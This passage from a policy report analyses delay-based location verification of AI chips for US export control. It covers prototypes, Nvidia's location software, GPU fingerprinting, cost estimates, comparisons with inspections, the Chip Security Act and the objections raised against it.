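Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on H100s. The landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers. Avellar and Grunewald call this demonstration a "rudimentary" version of the approach. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, refers to more than one working prototype.

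Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald say who built the prototype or give figures for its accuracy, its signing time, the number of chips or the distances involved. The demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, which supports Brass and Aarne's guess about existing hardware. A regulator could not tell from it how many honest chips would pass or whether anyone tried to cheat.

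The use of Google's servers suggests that an operator could set up landmarks quickly without buying machines. But rented servers would give the operator less control than Brass and Aarne wanted. They recommended machines stripped down to run only the landmark software, kept in locked cages and connected to a data centre's network through as little equipment as possible.

### Nvidia's own location software

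In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were operating in. Nvidia had shown it privately but not yet released it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software would be an optional update that uses the confidential computing features of Nvidia's GPUs, the same family of features Brass and Aarne had pointed to.

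Nvidia published more details the next day. The software is mainly meant to help data centre operators monitor large numbers of chips, including their power use, temperature and faults. It estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as good as those other internet-based services provide, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia also planned to make the software open-source so outside researchers could look for weaknesses.

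PC Guide describes the product as an opt-in program and compares its accuracy to that of IP geolocation, which looks up a computer's internet address in a database. That is a low standard for enforcement. Cho and colleagues call such databases "notoriously full of errors", and Brass and Aarne had rejected internet addresses as evidence. Measuring delays could make Nvidia's software harder to fool, but only if the GPU signs the timed reply, and it is unclear from public descriptions whether it does.

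In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald wrote that Nvidia was still developing the technology and would reportedly introduce it on Blackwell chips. The company has adopted the basic principle of Brass and Aarne's proposal, but for a different purpose. An operator who installs the software wants to know where its own chips are and has no reason to cheat. A smuggler can decline to install it, and this would not look suspicious unless a government or Nvidia required owners to use it.

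### Recognising a chip without its key

An attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its on-chip key, so Tee and Happel looked for a way to recognise the chip without a key. Their program makes the many processing units on a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Because manufacturing leaves every GPU slightly different, the order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

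A single fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a number called a seed, which changes the timing and gives the chip a different fingerprint for each seed. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before sale. Later, a landmark would send one of these seeds, compare the result with the record and never use that seed again.

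In a test on 24 rented H200s, the program ran ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and the other two as checks. A single check identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of hundreds of thousands, and Tee and Happel say that larger numbers of chips would probably require more fingerprints per chip. Checks also use up seeds, so enough records have to be made before a chip is sold. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. At eight runs per seed, making enough records for one check a day over five years would take nearly 12 hours per chip, while monthly checks would need only about 23 minutes.

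Tee and Happel have also yet to establish that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay tested a different kind of fingerprint, which measures how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. On one RTX 5090, it barely changed during six hours of heavy use. They also used it to distinguish that chip from an RTX PRO 6000, a different model, but a smuggler's decoy would more likely be the same model as the missing chip.

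Timing is the biggest obstacle to using Tee and Happel's program for location. They recognise that an attacker could hide a longer journey if the program's running time varied, or if the attacker ran it faster, for example by overclocking the chip. A 1% change in a 2.9-second run is 29 ms, equivalent to 2,900 kilometres, or about twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. The program can already identify a chip in a small group, but a landmark could use it to tell which country the chip is in only if the program ran far faster or its running time were almost perfectly constant.

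## Estimates of cost and value for enforcement

### What the landmarks would cost

Brass and Aarne expected the whole scheme to cost less than $1,000,000 over several years. The only figures they give in support are in a footnote about servers. They thought global coverage would need several dozen landmarks at most. Each would cost about $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data centre fees and maintenance. They called these numbers "extremely tentative". For 36 landmarks over three years, the total is well under $1 million:

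| Cost of 36 landmarks | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $54,000 | $108,000 |
| Three years of running costs | $216,000 | $702,000 |
| Total | $270,000 | $810,000 |

The margin below $1 million is fairly small. At the higher prices, the three-year total would pass $1 million with the 45th landmark, and 36 landmarks would cost almost $1.3 million over five years. The footnote covers only the servers, not the chip registry, the staff who would follow up suspicious results, or the work of writing and testing the firmware.

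Avellar and Grunewald give much higher figures of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit these to Brass and Aarne, but the 2024 paper contains neither a separate firmware estimate nor the annual range. The range probably comes from a later IAPS estimate that Transformer reported in 2025, of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Multiplying these numbers gives the same range. Transformer attributes the firmware figure to research by Grunewald's colleagues.

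The new annual cost is 35 to 53 times what 36 landmark servers would cost to run at Brass and Aarne's prices. Part of the increase comes from using more servers, probably because the task is harder. An unsigned implementation plan that builds on the 2024 paper cites research that used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States to locate devices to within about 100 kilometres. Brass and Aarne's several dozen landmarks only had to show that chips were not in restricted countries. The plan also overstates the American result, since Sheng and colleagues achieved that precision for only about 45% of honest devices.

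The rest of the increase comes from the annual price of each server, $25,000, which is almost four times Brass and Aarne's highest running cost. Transformer does not explain this figure, but the figure may include security and staff costs that the footnote left out. A network built only to catch smuggling could cost less than the new range. AI Frontiers notes that a network concentrated around high-risk countries could be smaller and cheaper than a global one, and that its operator could rent servers.

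The most expensive version of the network would cost $12.5 million a year. That is little money for Nvidia, which earned $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year according to CNAS, but it would be a heavy expense for BIS, whose entire budget for export enforcement was about $55 million in 2024. The cost is small compared with the value of the chips at stake. In one smuggling case that CNAS describes, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, $12.5 million would buy 250 chips.

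### What a simulation can show

The benefits are harder to estimate than the costs, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert or how many smugglers would give up. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET tried to avoid this problem by comparing methods with one another.

They considered physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and delay-based verification met all four of their criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each of these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based verification in any scenario.

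A simplified model shows how such a comparison can be informative when the scale of smuggling is unknown. Let D be the number of diverted chips, p the share of all chips that a method checks, s the chance that a check exposes a diverted chip, and K the cost. The expected number of diverted chips found per dollar is:

D × p × s / K

The share of chips that smugglers have diverted affects the total value of each method, but not which one finds more diverted chips for the same money. Suppose a country has imported a million chips, and $10 million pays for either delay-based checks on 500,000 of them or inspections of 50,000. Suppose also that either method exposes 80% of the diverted chips it covers. If smugglers have diverted 1% of the million, the delay-based checks find 4,000 chips and the inspections find 400. If they have diverted 10%, the totals are 40,000 and 4,000, so the delay-based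 checks still find ten times as many.

CSET's ranking is more reliable than any estimate of how many chips the scheme would catch. Feldgoise pointed out that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. The true total is twice the known amount if 50% is hidden, and ten times if 90% is.

Using many scenarios guards against a wrong guess about a price or a detection rate, but not against an assumption that all the scenarios share. For example, if smugglers learned to copy on-chip keys, s would fall sharply for delay-based checks but stay the same for inspections. Inspectors can also do better than the simple model suggests by choosing suspicious sites. Feldgoise said that delay-based verification has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness" and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up leads. He thought the extra cost would deter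 some smugglers, but that nobody could know how many.

BIS may be unable to recover a diverted chip even after finding it. Grunewald told Transformer that the shell companies that import chips disappear after shipping them on to China. A failed check would then mainly help BIS identify the distributor and prevent the next sale.

False alarms would reduce the benefit. If 500,000 chips reported their locations and 2% of the compliant ones got inconclusive results, investigators would have about 10,000 false alarms to explain. CNAS found that one US export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Brass and Aarne expected regulators to examine chips in groups with the same buyer or shipper, which would reduce thousands of alarms to a more manageable number of cases. The unsigned plan also recommends repeating measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

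### Inspections, returned chips and dummy servers

Avellar and Grunewald compared six ways to verify where exported chips are:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive |
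| Requests to return random chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald, like CSET, rate delay-based verification highly, but they are more favourable than CSET to having owners mail in chips for inspection. CSET rejected that method as not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could put a missing chip's serial number on another chip or send a replica, so they want trained staff to examine what arrives.

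Under their proposal, BIS would name chips at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. If an owner has diverted 10% of its chips, a request for 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip, compared with about 18% if the owner has diverted only 1%. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be modest, since one American computing centre already replaces about nine of every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults.

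Returned chips would also help with the main blind spot of delay-based verification, which is chips in transit or in a warehouse. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to press reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices could reveal a diversion in transit, but only in the shipments the authorities choose to track. CNAS suggests that sellers ask buyers to verify every chip within a month of shipping. A missed deadline would alert the seller, though possibly after the chips had reached China.

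Delay-based checks are most useful when a chip moves after someone has inspected it. In the $120 million case, a broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any inspectors from Nvidia. The chips stayed there for some weeks before going to China. Neither an inspector nor a monthly delay-based check would have found anything wrong during those weeks, but in checks after the move the chips would have replied too slowly or not at all.

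The Super Micro indictment alleges a more elaborate deception, in which the defendants, including an executive and another senior employee, had already shipped the real servers to China by the time of the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the defendants set out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. If the allegations are true, they show that a visual check may prove little.

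A replica with no working chip has no on-chip key, so it cannot sign a landmark's challenge. If BIS had required delay-based checks, the owner would have had to explain why none of the servers could respond. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify that equipment works and suggest confirming serial numbers with attestation from a powered-on chip. They propose delay-based verification as the routine check, video for corroboration, and visits for high-risk exports and suspicious results.

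### The Chip Security Act

Congress has considered requiring location verification through the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on May 9, 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others from both parties introduced a House version six days later. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips.

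The House version would require verification but leave the method open. The options in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, include delay-based verification, periodic on-site audits and, for chips under the continuous control of an American company or its subsidiary, certification by that company. The August text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism "that permits location verification", using technology feasible and appropriate at enactment.

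This flexibility is useful because on-site audits would allow companies to keep some data centres disconnected from the internet, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. But it could also weaken the law. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies choose between physical checks and software, yet a smuggler would prefer the kind of check that the Super Micro defendants allegedly passed by deception. CSET recommends a stricter rule, under which BIS would accept only methods that meet all four criteria.

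The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It had apparently not become law by October 30, when CSET published the interview in which Feldgoise called it "proposed".

### Objections from industry and critics

In a July 2025 letter quoted by Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements. They called for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation and warned that the measures could cost too much without achieving their goals. In May, Joseph Hoefer had similarly argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that the proposal was "not currently a viable solution" and risked doing more harm than good.

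The claim that the technology is infeasible has become hard to defend. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia acknowledged in 2025 that it could develop a system to report limited information about a chip's location. It later built its own location software. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks AI chips across its data centres for security. However, Google is checking its own chips, so its system doesn't have to deal with a dishonest owner. The trade groups' request for testing is reasonable, because there are no published results for either the H100 prototype or Nvidia's software against an owner who is trying to cheat.

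The industry also had reason to worry about the schedule, because the original bill allowed 180 days and critics said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. IAPS estimated that a firmware update could take as little as six months, and the August text allows up to a year. A firmware update could therefore meet the deadline for chips that already have suitable security hardware, but older chips may lack it.

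Critics have also compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan to build a backdoor into encrypted communications. They worry that a mandatory feature would give attackers, or the US government, a way into customers' systems. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that delay-based verification would reveal nothing about a customer's data or the chip's exact location.

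The system around the signed reply carries some risk, even if the reply itself does not. Under the unsigned plan, owners would have to change their network settings because firewalls normally block the messages landmarks would send. Faulty or compromised firmware could also do more than sign replies. These risks are a reason to keep the software small and open to outside review, and to allow audits at sites that cannot safely connect.

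A "kill switch" would be more dangerous, because anyone who gained control of it could disable other people's chips. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The Act therefore could not be used to require Brass and Aarne's region locking, but it does not clearly stop a company from adding it.

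Even a secure feature could drive customers away if they did not trust it. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a mandate would give the impression of growing US government control. The Chinese government has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded that they contain no backdoors or kill switches. If foreign buyers shared these suspicions, some might turn to Huawei.

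Technical evidence can't fully answer this objection, because it concerns what buyers believe. Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind American ones in quality and scale, which limited buyers' alternatives. Location verification could also help sales if it made the US government confident enough to approve exports it would otherwise refuse. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a BIS authorisation for foreign data centres that required applicants to be able to show that chips had stayed in the country. BIS named delay-based verification as one way to show this. Buyers may view verification more favourably if they get chips sooner in return.

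The case for verification also depends on the US government wanting to keep the chips out of China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the publication Transformer that this desire "may not exist for much longer". Licensed sales of the H200 have since reduced the need to smuggle that chip, but buyers still have a reason to smuggle better ones.

### Who would verify, and with what authority

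Brass and Aarne suggested that chip manufacturers or a government agency such as BIS could run the system. Most later proposals give manufacturers the larger role. Avellar and Grunewald propose that manufacturers write the firmware and set up the landmarks, and that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check. CNAS proposes that the chip designer keep a list of chips and buyers, investigate when a notable batch goes missing, and inform BIS.

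Manufacturers have the money and technical knowledge to verify chip locations, but they profit from the sales they would be checking. CNAS found that exporters have little incentive to learn more about their distribution networks. Under current rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells a chip unless they know that the reseller intends to divert it. Under BIS guidance, warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a company may not deliberately avoid learning about them. A failed location check would probably be such a sign, so a company that verified locations voluntarily could increase its legal exposure. Mandatory verification would remove this incentive not to check. Independent auditors could reduce the conflict of interest, but BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

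Brass and Aarne also asked what legal obstacles the scheme might face in the United States and abroad. US export rules apply to foreign companies that resell controlled chips, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them without another government's agreement. Arrests require an indictment and usually extradition, and investigators may need a foreign government's help to see company records or visit a site. The general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs, so BIS would have to expand those rules to compare replies with current inventories. Data centres in one special authorisation programme already keep such logs and report twice a year.

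They also asked whether efforts to track nuclear materials or firearms offered any lessons. Avellar and Grunewald draw one from Iraq, where international inspectors who relied heavily on visits to nuclear facilities failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The inspectors' agency later began to combine visits with wider information about each country. A chip regulator could make a similar mistake if it checked only the chips that report, because the most important ones may never have connected.

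Brass and Aarne ask what oversight would protect civil liberties, and the question is still largely open. Coarse measurements and repeated tests would limit some of the harm, but a regulator would still need rules on who may see the data, how long to keep it, and how an owner can challenge a failed check. These rules would matter most if BIS could refuse an owner further chips because of an inconclusive result.
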